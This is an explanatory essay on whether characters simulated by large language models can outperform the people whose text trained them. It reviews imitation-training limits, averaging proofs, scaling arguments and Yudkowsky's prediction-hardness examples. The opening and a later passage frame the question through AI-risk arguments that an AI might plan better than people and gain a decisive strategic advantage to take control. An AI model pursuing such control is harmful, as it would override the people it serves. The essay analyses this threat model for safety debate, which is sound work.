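# Whether a simulated character can be more capable than what its training data depicts

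## Predictors, characters and what "more capable" means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on mostly human writing. The text it generates usually has a speaker, such as a physician answering a patient, a villain in a play, or the polite assistant of a chat product. Whether such a speaker can be more capable than the people whose writing the network learned from is disputed in AI safety. The network learns by imitating those people, which suggests that it can't surpass them, but it has also learned from more text than any one of them has read.

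The dispute matters because some writers on AI risk fear that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control against all opposition. The opposition would be people, who also make plans, so the argument relies largely on the AI planning better than people can. If the characters that a language model produces can never do that, the argument is much weaker for this kind of AI. It would still have some force, since a lead might also come from speed or sheer numbers.

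### How a language model produces text

The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write these probabilities as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The predictor is the trained network when it is used to assign these probabilities.

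Training lowers the loss, which is the average, over all tokens in the data, of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gave 1/2 to one actual token and 1/8 to the next, the two values (in base 2) are 1 and 3, and the loss is 2. The network lowers its loss by matching the text, even where the text is wrong about the world. If nine writers in ten finish "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and the tenth writes "Sydney", the network with the lowest loss gives 90% probability to "Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney".

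Predicting text can take skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?". To continue it correctly, a network needs some version of the method for long multiplication. Training a network only to predict existing data is called imitation training, and a model with no other training is called a base model.

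To generate text from a predictor, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This is called sampling. Before each draw, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Say the network gives 60% to a right answer and 40% to a wrong one. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1, without changing the network, raises the chance of drawing the right answer from 60% to about 98%.

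The starting text matters at least as much. Conditioning means supplying some text, or a label, so that the model predicts what would follow it. For example, the model should predict different moves for a chess game headed with two grandmasters' ratings than for one headed with two beginners' ratings. Early assistants worked this way. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

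Commercial chat products go through a further stage called reward training, or reinforcement learning. A person, another model or an automatic check scores the model's outputs, and the training algorithm changes the network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For the multiplication above, a check could give one point to every reply that ends in 9,716 and none to the rest. Nobody has to write a good reply first, so an argument that a model cannot surpass what it copies applies most directly to imitation training.

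### The simulator and its characters

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by a writer using the name janus. As the blog Astral Codex Ten retells it, earlier theorists had expected an AI to be an agent with a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions, but a base model was none of these. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern what happens to a person sitting an exam but do not sit the exam themselves. In the same way, the model is a simulator, which can speak as George Washington and then as Darth Vader. Janus calls these simulated speakers "simulacra", and other writers call them "personas" or characters.

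Shanahan and colleagues count the sampling loop as part of the simulator, so characters exist only while the loop runs. They also note that the model does not start with one fixed character. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot that has been asked to think of an object. If the user gives up and the chatbot reveals the object, regenerating that reply will sometimes produce a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A character's ability can be undetermined in the same way. A prompt that says only "the doctor replied" fits both brilliant doctors and bad ones.

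Reward training narrows the range of characters a model tends to play. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises an account by Marks and colleagues in which later training makes the model more likely to play one helpful assistant but leaves it able to play the other characters.

A predictor's ability is how well it predicts, while a character's ability is how well the character does whatever it is attempting, such as passing a test. If an ideal predictor is given the first page of an average pupil's maths paper, its continuation will contain that pupil's kind of mistakes at that pupil's rate, and earn an average mark. A better predictor makes the paper more faithful to the pupil's work, not better at maths. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes this point with an actress who plays your errors. She knows you well enough to guess which ones you will make, which is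 a different skill from making them.

Everyone can agree that a predictor's ability sets a ceiling on the abilities of its characters. Shanahan and colleagues put the simulator's capacity at no less than the sum of the capacities of all its characters. A strong character is therefore evidence of a strong predictor, but a weak character is little evidence of a weak one. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which somebody states that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted a character who gets things wrong or may not have known better, and the line alone does not settle which. The dispute is over whether the training data sets a lower ceiling than the predictor does.

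Real models have a mixed record of portraying ordinary people accurately. One approach is to train a model for the task. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) cites Centaur, which Binz and colleagues tuned on a dataset of psychology experiments to predict and simulate human behaviour. Asking a model to play an ordinary person works much less well. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) collected over 71,000 answers to reading-comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They then told six models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old, adding that the student may not always answer correctly. The comparison group of pupils got 69% right, while the models got between 96% and 98.5%. Random guessing, which would get 38% right, produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than the models did.

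This does limit the claim that models portray average people well, but less than it seems to, because all six models were tuned to be assistants and worked from a one-line description. The study did not try having a base model continue a real child's half-finished test, which is a different task. The wording of the description may also have raised scores. If most pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score far above a typical pupil.

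### Depicted and demonstrated ability

The Norwegian prompt described a level of ability without giving examples of it. Training text can also convey a person's ability by description or by example. Depicted ability is the ability a person is described as having, as when a novelist calls a detective a genius. Demonstrated ability is the ability evident in the work that appears in the text, such as a correct proof, a won game or a correct diagnosis. The detective's deductions are only as good as the novelist could make them, and the novelist knew who the culprit was before starting to write.

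The more interesting question is whether a character can exceed the ability that its training data demonstrates. The literal question, whether it can exceed what the data depicts, has an uninteresting answer because fiction already depicts minds with no limits.

Describing a character can change what a model does. Marks and colleagues report an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although this training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Astral Codex Ten repeats an anecdote from janus's essay in which a model answered a question poorly, then answered it well when the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer. But the first model could presumably already write German from other text in its training,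 and the second may have been able to give the good answer all along, so neither case shows a description producing a skill that no text had demonstrated.

### Four standards for beating people

"More capable than people" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about imitation is easier to follow once these meanings are separated. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) sets out four standards. Let a be the true answer to a question, c the model's answer (in practice, always some character's answer) and hᵢ the answer of person i out of n people. Each standard sets an upper limit on the model's mean squared error, E[(a − c)²], where E is the average over questions.

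| Standard | The bar, in words | The bar, in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | (1/n) Σᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Medium | the error of the people's averaged answer | E[(a − (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ)²] |
| Strong | the error of the best single person | minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²] |

Three people and two questions are enough to pull these apart. Here everyone guesses too high.

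| | Truth | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50 | 51 | 57 | 54 | 54 |
| Question 2 | 80 | 84 | 81 | 87 | 84 |

Ana's squared errors are 1 and 16, which average 8.5. Ben's average is 25 and Cleo's is 32.5. The weak bar is the mean of those three averages, 22. The averaged answer is off by 4 on both questions, so the medium bar is 16. The strong bar is 8.5, the average of the best single person, Ana. The super-strong bar uses the best answer to each question, Ana's on question 1 and Ben's on question 2. Both are off by 1, so the bar is 1.

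A model that reproduces the averaged answer has an error of 16, so it meets the weak and medium standards but does worse than Ana. A model that is off by 2 on each question has an error of 4 and does better than every individual overall, although on each question somebody was more accurate. Only a model that is off by no more than about 1 meets all four standards.

Cunningham notes that medium and strong cannot be ranked, and a small change to the example shows why. If Ben answers 43 to question 1 instead of 57, and Cleo answers 73 to question 2 instead of 87, their errors stay the same size but now fall below the truth. The weak, strong and super-strong bars therefore stay at 22, 8.5 and 1. The averaged answers become 49.3 and 79.3, which lowers the medium bar from 16 to 0.44. A model that only averaged would now beat the best person on each question.

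That last result is in tension with Cunningham's view. He thinks imitation can easily meet the weak, medium and strong standards by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that super-strong performance would take something more, and he derives five mechanisms in all. Mathematically, averaging alone can sometimes meet the super-strong standard. It rarely will with a large crowd whose errors are independent, because among a hundred guessers somebody nearly always lands closer to the truth than the average does, if only by luck. The super-strong standard is a severe and slightly unfair test because the best guesser on each question is chosen with hindsight.

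All four standards need a true answer that does not depend on what people think. Cunningham says the meaning of a sentence has no such answer. A sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so a model cannot understand it better than everyone. Many benchmarks have a related defect. Their answer keys are human labels, so a model that detected something the labellers missed would lose marks.

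Whether a plan succeeds does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. A planner that meets only the weak standard is no threat to anyone with competent advisers. An argument from decisive strategic advantage needs a planner that meets at least the strong standard, and probably more, because its opponents can consult a different specialist on each matter and pool their judgement. Even meeting the super-strong standard would not quite settle whether the planner has such an advantage, because Cunningham's model deals with separate questions, while a plan is a chain of steps in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

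## The view that a character cannot exceed the people it was learned from

The simplest conclusion from imitation training is that a bigger network trained on more text will more closely match the people who wrote that text, and that none of its characters will be cleverer than they were. Those who hold this view disagree about how firm the limit is. One version has a short mathematical proof, although real training only partly meets the proof's conditions.

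### A closer likeness of the same people

Dearnaley (2023) makes the argument informally in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. "FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it far surpasses humans, and Dearnaley doubts that a language model could easily do this. He starts from the point illustrated by the average pupil's maths paper, that a better predictor makes a character more lifelike without making it cleverer. A very large model could portray somebody with an IQ of 100 better than any novelist or improv actor, but that character would still have an IQ of 100.

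He then imagines a network large enough to simulate someone with an IQ of 1,000. As a base model it would never do so, because nobody with an IQ of 1,000, or even 200, wrote any of its training text. He admits that the number is loose. Test makers scale IQ to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts a score of 160 at about one person in 32,000 and a score of 200 at about one in 76 billion. A score of 1,000 can only stand for a mind that takes far more computation to simulate. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. None of the training text comes from beyond the human range, so a predictor that has learned how often each kind of writer appears in it has no basis for predicting a more capable kind.

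### Asking for more intelligence than the data contain

A developer could still tune or prompt the model to play someone smarter than any of its sources, but the model would have to extrapolate. Dearnaley guesses that it could "probably" reach an IQ of 180, "maybe" 200 and "perhaps" 220. He grants 240 for the sake of argument but doubts that a model could go much further. So he does not hold the strict form of the view. A character with an IQ of 240 would be smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and would presumably meet Cunningham's strong standard of beating the best single person.

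Dearnaley's reason is that some effects of intelligence are much easier to extrapolate than others. It is easy to guess that a smarter mind will solve the usual problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and nearly as easy to guess that it will know more words and reliably solve problems that a less intelligent mind solves only occasionally. It is harder to extrapolate to problems that the less intelligent mind would never solve, because the data contain no examples of anyone solving them. It is even harder to predict how new abilities will combine with each other and with old ones. A genius who grew up among equals, with teachers and predecessors of the same calibre, would also know a great deal that a lone genius would not. He thinks the effects that are hard to extrapolate matter far more than the easy ones.

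As evidence, he points to films in which screenwriters of ordinary intelligence give their geniuses a predictable set of mistakes, and most viewers enjoy the result anyway. The same gap between depicted and demonstrated ability may be a further obstacle for a language model, because its training text is full of supposed geniuses who think like their authors. But screenwriters are trying to entertain, and a genius who made no mistakes might leave them without a plot. Their failures are weak evidence about how well a network could continue a trend it had fitted across millions of real writers.

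The easy effects may also matter more than Dearnaley allows, at least for planning. Suppose two planners have the same abilities, but one makes fewer mistakes. If a plan has twenty steps and every step must be right, a planner who gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about 12% of the time, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time.

The one reasonable way Dearnaley sees to get past an IQ of 240 is to have the IQ-240 characters write a new internet's worth of text and train a new model on it. He relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, a finding that training text should grow in proportion to the size of the network. If 2.4 times the IQ takes 2.4 times the network, it also takes 2.4 times the text, and each word takes 2.4 times as much computation to write. Generating the new text therefore takes 2.4 × 2.4, or 5.76, times as much computation as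 generating the first internet would have, and people had already written that one. In general, multiplying IQ by k multiplies the computation by k². If computing power grows only k-fold between rounds, each round takes k times as long as the one before. Some of the new text would also have to report real experiments, which somebody would have to carry out.

This arithmetic shows how costs could grow faster than progress, not that they will. IQ ranks people, so we can't say that a score of 240 represents 2.4 times as much intelligence as a score of 100. Dearnaley also says that he cherry-picked the growth rate of computing power to get an interesting result, and that computing power would probably grow faster early on. In a postscript, he makes an exception for mathematics, and perhaps coding, where a computer can check answers quickly and cheaply. He thinks developers might generate enough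 good training data in these fields to go far beyond human level. He suspects that too few other sciences allow this kind of checking for the exception to apply widely.

### Why a perfect imitator only averages its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a strict version of the view in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained by imitation scores higher than all of its sources, and their first proposition gives conditions under which this cannot happen.

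Suppose there are k sources. Given an input x, such as a question or a chess position, source i produces the output y with probability fᵢ(y|x). To build the training data, somebody draws inputs at random and has a randomly chosen source respond to each. The outputs for any input then follow the average of the sources' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A network minimizes its loss by matching these frequencies exactly, as in the example of the writers who disagreed about Australia's capital. A perfect imitator is therefore the mixture f̄, and sampling from it is equivalent to picking a source at random and giving that source's answer.

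Now let r(x, y) be the reward for an output, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R be the average reward over all inputs. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, which means that mixing the sources' probabilities mixes their scores in the same proportions:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The last step holds because an average is never larger than its largest member. If one source is right 60% of the time and another 50%, a perfect imitator of an equal mix of the two is right 55% of the time. The imitator matches the best source only if all the sources are equally good.

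It makes no difference if the two sources know different things. For example, source A might be able to answer six of ten questions, and source B five.

| Number of questions | Source A | Source B | Perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | wrong | right half the time |
| 4 | wrong | right | right half the time |
| 1 | right | right | always right |
| Score out of 10 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A and B know all ten answers between them, but the imitator still scores 5.5 because when only one of them is right, it is equally likely to copy either. Similarly, an imitator of Ana, Ben and Cleo from the earlier example would have an expected squared error of 22, which equals the weak standard, the average of the three people's squared errors.

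The output y can also be a whole text, so the result covers plans as well as short answers. A perfect predictor that samples one token at a time produces each complete text as often as the sources would write it. If their plans for some task work 30% of the time on average, so will the imitator's. Conditioning can raise that rate by narrowing the mixture. If the prompt makes clear that source A is writing, the imitator of A and B rises from 55% to 60%, but no higher.

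Some practitioners state this limit as a rule. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reward training with small budgets, Verma (2026) holds that perfect imitation only matches the demonstrators, and gives this as a reason to train with rewards instead.

### Where the proof's conditions fail

The rule follows only if the proof's conditions hold, and Zhang and colleagues openly make several assumptions, including that every source is equally likely to respond to every input. The bound would still hold if the sources had unequal shares that stayed the same across questions. If A wrote three quarters of the answers on every topic, the imitator would score 57.5%, still below A's 60%. The bound can fail when the shares change with the question, as they do on the internet, because people tend to write about what they know. If only those who knew the answer had replied to each of the ten questions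 above, the imitator would get all ten right and beat both of its sources with no change to the sampling. The bias can also lower the imitator's score on topics where cranks write more than experts.

The proof also assumes that every source meets the same inputs and that the model faces nothing at test time that was absent from training. In chess, these assumptions fail early in the game. Zhang and colleagues note that after about move 15 the data are very unlikely to contain the same position from several players, so the network has no move frequencies to match. It has to generalise from similar positions, and the proof doesn't establish whether its move will be better or worse than a source's. Most requests to a chatbot are probably new in the same way. A request for a plan to do something nobody has attempted certainly is, so the proof is least informative about the kind of planning that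 worries writers on AI risk.

The bound also depends on sampling, because it applies to a model that draws each output with exactly the probability it has learned. A user can get around it by lowering the temperature, which the same paper shows can lift a model above its best source, or by drawing twenty answers and keeping one that passes a test. The bound does seem to hold when a model samples at its learned probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on the games of weaker chess players, the models surpassed the best of those players only at low temperatures.

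The last assumption is that the data is unlimited and the network can fit any pattern. No real network meets these conditions, and falling short of them could raise or lower its score.

The remaining result is that faithful copying, with nothing added, does not improve on the best source. Anyone who thinks a character can do better has to explain what besides copying makes that possible.

### The argument from the limits of human data

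Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reach a similar conclusion without a theorem. Both work on reinforcement learning, and Silver played a central part in developing AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but write that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks".

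Part of their case is that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data good enough to improve an already strong system, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. Outsiders can't easily check this, because commercial models also go through reward training and their test scores don't show which kind of training produced a gain. Even if it is true, a shortage of good text would explain why models stop improving but not at what level they stop.

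Silver and Sutton also argue that existing text can't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside what people currently understand, and that it passes on its writers' mistakes. They imagine training a system on human thought from earlier periods. It might explain a physical problem by spirits if the material were 5,000 years old, by God if it were 1,000 years old, and by Newton's mechanics if it were 300 years old. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. They say a system that can't test its beliefs against the world becomes an echo chamber for what people already think.

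The thought experiment is convincing about what such a system would say by default, but less convincing about what it could work out. If a model trained on ancient texts is asked what causes thunder, the most probable continuation is what an ancient writer would have written. But a network that has learned long multiplication can give products that nobody has ever written down, so a result missing from the data may still be within reach. How far this extends to science depends on how much of science only requires applying methods already in the text, and how much requires observations that nobody had made.

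Silver and Sutton extend the limit to systems that learn from human ratings, because such a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The standard example is Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls that the experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the win. If those experts had been scoring each move, they might have trained the program not to play it. Still, this limit is higher than the one on pure imitation, because people can often recognise a better proof or design than they could have produced.

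Silver has since acted on this argument. Kahn reports that he left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build a superintelligence that learns for itself. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reported that he sees language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He proposes training with rewards that come from the world, for example from a patient's heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. This is a proposal for getting past the limit, and it does not change the claim about imitation.

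### Work that no single person did

An obvious reply is that the internet contains a lot of work that no individual could have produced. A Wikipedia article may have hundreds of editors, and a scientific paper may have several authors and reviewers. The internet also contains records of games played by chess engines, programs that search through huge numbers of possible moves. Engines have been a match for the best human players since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

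The averaging result still holds after this reply, but the limit it sets is higher, because the proof doesn't require a source to be one person. If the sources include an edited encyclopedia that is right 90% of the time, along with the two people who are right 60% and 50% of the time, a perfect imitator of all three is right about 67% of the time, more often than either person. With a prompt that calls for an encyclopedia entry, it is right 90% of the time, which equals its best source but doesn't exceed it.

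*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a model trained by imitation cannot exceed its demonstrations when they are narrow or poor, but that imitation does not by itself set the limit on capability. The training loss is the same whether the text comes from people, a search program or a filter that keeps only high-scoring outputs. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a thousand hard problems, keep the solutions that pass a check and train a second model to imitate them. The second stage is pure imitation, but its source is the first model combined with the check, which may be better than any person at those problems.

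Dearnaley anticipated part of this reply. He expects a very capable base model to write in a single pass the kind of text that groups of people produce slowly through debate and many drafts. He calls this ability superhuman and useful, but thinks it will "top out" because the people in those groups had IQs between about 100 and 145. This seems right for text that people wrote, but it isn't right for engine games and machine-checked solutions, because their quality depends on how much searching and checking a computer has done.

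In most fields that matter for gaining power, such as politics and war, there is no engine and no quick way to check an answer, so the best sources are groups of people. A character that planned as well as the best of those groups would outclass any individual. But its opponents would also be groups, so on this view its advantage would have to come from producing in minutes what takes them weeks.

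## The view that predicting people requires exceeding them

Eliezer Yudkowsky considers how hard it is to predict the training text, whereas the arguments for a limit start from the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted in April 2023, he asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of everything on the internet. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) He thinks this job can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of the text had, because people can easily write things that nobody could predict.

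### Text that is harder to predict than to write

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing a line might pick 61 and 83, multiply them to get 5,063, and type "5063, 61, 83". A network that reads from left to right receives 5063 first and has to predict 61. The simplest method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which takes 18 divisions because 61 is the eighteenth prime. Finding 83 then takes only one more division.

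Partial skill at factoring lowers the loss partway. Suppose that all the primes on the list have two digits and that the smaller one always comes first. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a network that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of log₂ 21, or about 4.4, on the first prime. Reasoning about size lowers that loss. The smaller prime can't exceed the square root of 5,063, which is about 71. It can't be less than 5,063 ÷ 97, which is about 52, because 97 is the largest two-digit prime. That leaves only 53, 59, 61, 67 and 71.

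| What the network can do | Candidates for the first prime | Loss on the first prime |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the prime has two digits | 21 | 4.4 |
| Also works out how large it must be | 5 | 2.3 |
| Finds the factors | 1 | 0 |

Someone can write a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, without being able to factor the product. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers recover them from the product in a lifetime. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage this for large primes, but he uses the example to show that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whoever produced the text.

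The difficulty comes from the computation, since the line contains the same information in either direction. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of one-digit numbers, such as 3 × 4 = 12. Read forwards, each factor is a one-in-nine guess with a loss of 3.17 bits, and the digits of the product then add no loss. Read backwards, the final 2 appears in 12 of the 81 lines (2.75 bits), and the 1 before it appears in 4 of those 12 (1.58 bits). The 4 appears in one of those four (2 bits), and the 3 then adds no loss. The total is about 6.34 bits either way, so an ideal predictor does equally well in both directions.

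Real networks predict text less well backwards than forwards. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained identical networks on the same text in both directions, the loss was 0.76% higher backwards for English and 2.65% higher for French. This confirms that order matters to a predictor with limited computing power. But it doesn't show that lines like the factoring list are common, because those would make text easier to predict backwards.

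Yudkowsky's next example uses hash functions, which turn any text into a short, random-looking string of characters called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but with a good hash function, the only known way to recover the text from its hash is to guess texts and hash each one. If a web page gives a hash and then the original text, predicting the text means recovering it from the hash.

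Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real data. To fool the second network, the first could choose a text, compute its hash and print the hash first, as the human writer did. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that this depends on letting the GAN choose the whole line. If it had to complete a text someone else had started, its task would be even harder than the predictor's. He also thought that most people who call language models imitators mean that they predict the next token, so the contrast in Yudkowsky's title is partly about wording.

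Another reason results sections and news stories are harder to predict than to write is that their writers report what happened, while a predictor has to anticipate it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who know nothing about a new disease write down case histories, such as that of a bat farmer who arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak predictor guesses "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". A much better one would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

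The case histories make a better example than the hashes, because a network could learn the pattern gradually from many patients. But a medical researcher who read all the histories might find the same pattern, so the example shows how a predictor could exceed the people who wrote the text, but not necessarily everyone who could read it. Predicting news leaves more room for superhuman skill, though it is hard for models too. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), general-purpose models in May 2026 were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast from users of the website Metaculus, but were still far less accurate than professional forecasters.

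Yudkowsky also points to text that people polish for hours or days. A network predicts each token of it in a single pass through its layers, which he loosely puts at 200 steps for GPT-4. This example is weaker than it looks because the network is given every finished word before the one it is predicting, so it never has to compose the whole text at once.

In Yudkowsky's last example, someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Making up nonsense takes no effort, but a mind that could give "mongo" a 20% probability would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well. Yudkowsky says GPTs are not at this level.

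### What follows about training

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a standard formula that makes the conclusion exact. The average loss splits into two parts:

L = H(P) + D(P ∥ Q)

P stands for the true probabilities of the text and Q for the network's. H(P), the entropy, is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove, because the text really could have continued in several ways. D(P ∥ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. On the factoring line, the product determines the first prime, so its entropy is zero and a better predictor could remove the whole loss of 4.4.

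A network that predicted text as well as the best person would still have a positive D, so it could lower its loss by improving. This refutes the claim that training on human text must stop rewarding improvement once a model is as clever as the writers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had heard that claim from skilled Google engineers, who gave it up when they heard the hash example.

Training may never reach such skill, because the network may be too small or the training algorithm may never find the right method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the structure that a predictor with limited computing power can learn from data, called epiplexity, from the part that looks random to it. Hashes and randomly generated keys have negligible learnable structure. A network can improve on the factoring list with small primes by reasoning about size before it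 can factor, but a good hash function allows no such partial progress. A real network would therefore learn almost nothing from Yudkowsky's clearest example of a task beyond human ability.

Finzi and colleagues do support his broader conclusion with a different argument. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules decide which cells on a grid live or die at each step, and patterns emerge that travel across the grid. A predictor with unlimited computing power could just apply the rules, but a limited one does better by learning what kinds of pattern there are and how they behave, which is more structure than the generating program contains. So a predictor can learn things that nobody put into the data. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not guarantee that these things will be useful for some other task.

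### Whether the task is harder than being human

Yudkowsky ended his post by calling it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that text prediction does not stop at the human level, but he thought the comparison was wrong. He argued that human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider to detect the Higgs boson, and predicting those data required a model of a vast number of particle collisions. Kulveit concluded that, with unlimited resources, predicting the signals in a human retina would be as hard as predicting the internet.

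Kulveit attributes the differences between people and GPTs to the data they predict, their architectures and their limits. We can infer little about what a limited system will do from what its loss rewards in principle. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, and we learn hardly anything about their minds when they fail. He expected a network to devote little of its capacity to random strings, because a lot of computation would improve its predictions very little.

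Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit answered that this doesn't show GPT's task is harder than being human. He pointed out that a phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, but people can do many things that a phone can't. Yudkowsky then explained that he was arguing against the claim that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that this claim is wrong but still objected to the comparison.

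In a later review of the post, one reader added that the title is about what GPTs are, while the arguments are about the task developers train them on. Defenders read the disputed sentence as saying only that the task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability. Read that way, the sentence is true, and it is all Yudkowsky needs against the view he is criticizing. Kulveit's objection is still useful as a warning against inferring a system's ability from the difficulty of the task it is trained on.

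Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares language models to brains, which also learn by predicting. A child learns addition partly because it is the only way to predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". On this account, people face an unlimited prediction task from birth and still end up with human abilities, so such a task cannot be enough to produce an unlimited mind.

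Alexander's essay also supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that a predictor may not think as people do. Researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it tracks its position along the line with a curve that twists through six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. A writer does the same job without effort by looking at the edge of the page, so the finding shows that the model's methods can differ from people's, but not that it can do more than they can.

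### Copying the steps that people take

Christiano accepted that a perfect predictor would be far smarter than people, but he doubted that we can learn much about real predictors from it. He gave the example of a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the games takes no skill, because random play does as well. He thought that matching GPT-4's loss on text was probably much easier than doing what people do as well as they do it.

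Christiano was more interested in where a model's useful ability comes from. A user could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a person would write when reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the written reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He thought direct prediction was better in some respects, because a model has a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. But he expected copying human steps to be the most useful approach for most economically important tasks.

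A near-perfect predictor would gain almost nothing from such copying. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before any model was nearly that accurate, so in the meantime only experiments could show how much ability comes from copying.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made an observation that fits this view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models were bad at reasoning through several steps silently but quite good when they could think out loud. This ability belongs to characters, since it appears when a character reasons in words. The steps are the kind people take, but a character might take more of them than a person would, or make fewer mistakes.

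### From the predictor to its characters

Yudkowsky's examples are mainly about the predictor, which, like his actress, may be much cleverer than the people it plays. His argument is compatible with Dearnaley's because training could produce a predictor with superhuman skill whose characters are all as fallible as the people they resemble.

The factoring list is an exception. If a user starts a new line with a product, the model has to continue with its factors, so the skill appears in the output. Every line on the list gives the right factors, so the text demonstrates perfect factoring even though nobody factored anything to write it. This is consistent with the proof that a perfect imitator only averages its sources, because the proof limits the model to the ability demonstrated in the text, which can be greater than the writer's own.

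It is less clear how often this happens. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called titotal argued that a network trained on every human chess game and no computer games would learn to play like Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and would lose badly to the engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner first, a user could get superhuman play from a good enough predictor by telling it that White wins.

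Shlomi's claim is probably too strong. Suppose that people playing White in some chess position choose an ordinary move 99% of the time and win half of those games, and find a brilliant move 1% of the time and win 90% of those. The brilliant move then appears in 1.8% of the games White wins (0.009 out of 0.504). Telling a perfect predictor that White won nearly doubles the chance that it plays the brilliant move, but it still plays the ordinary one 98% of the time. The factoring list works because each product has only one possible pair of primes, whereas a victory in chess, war or politics could have come about in many ways, most of them ordinary.

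The doctors' case histories fall in between. A network with a theory of the new disease would use that theory to continue a patient's notes. But if a user asked a simulation of one of those doctors to explain the disease, the best prediction would be that the doctor didn't know.

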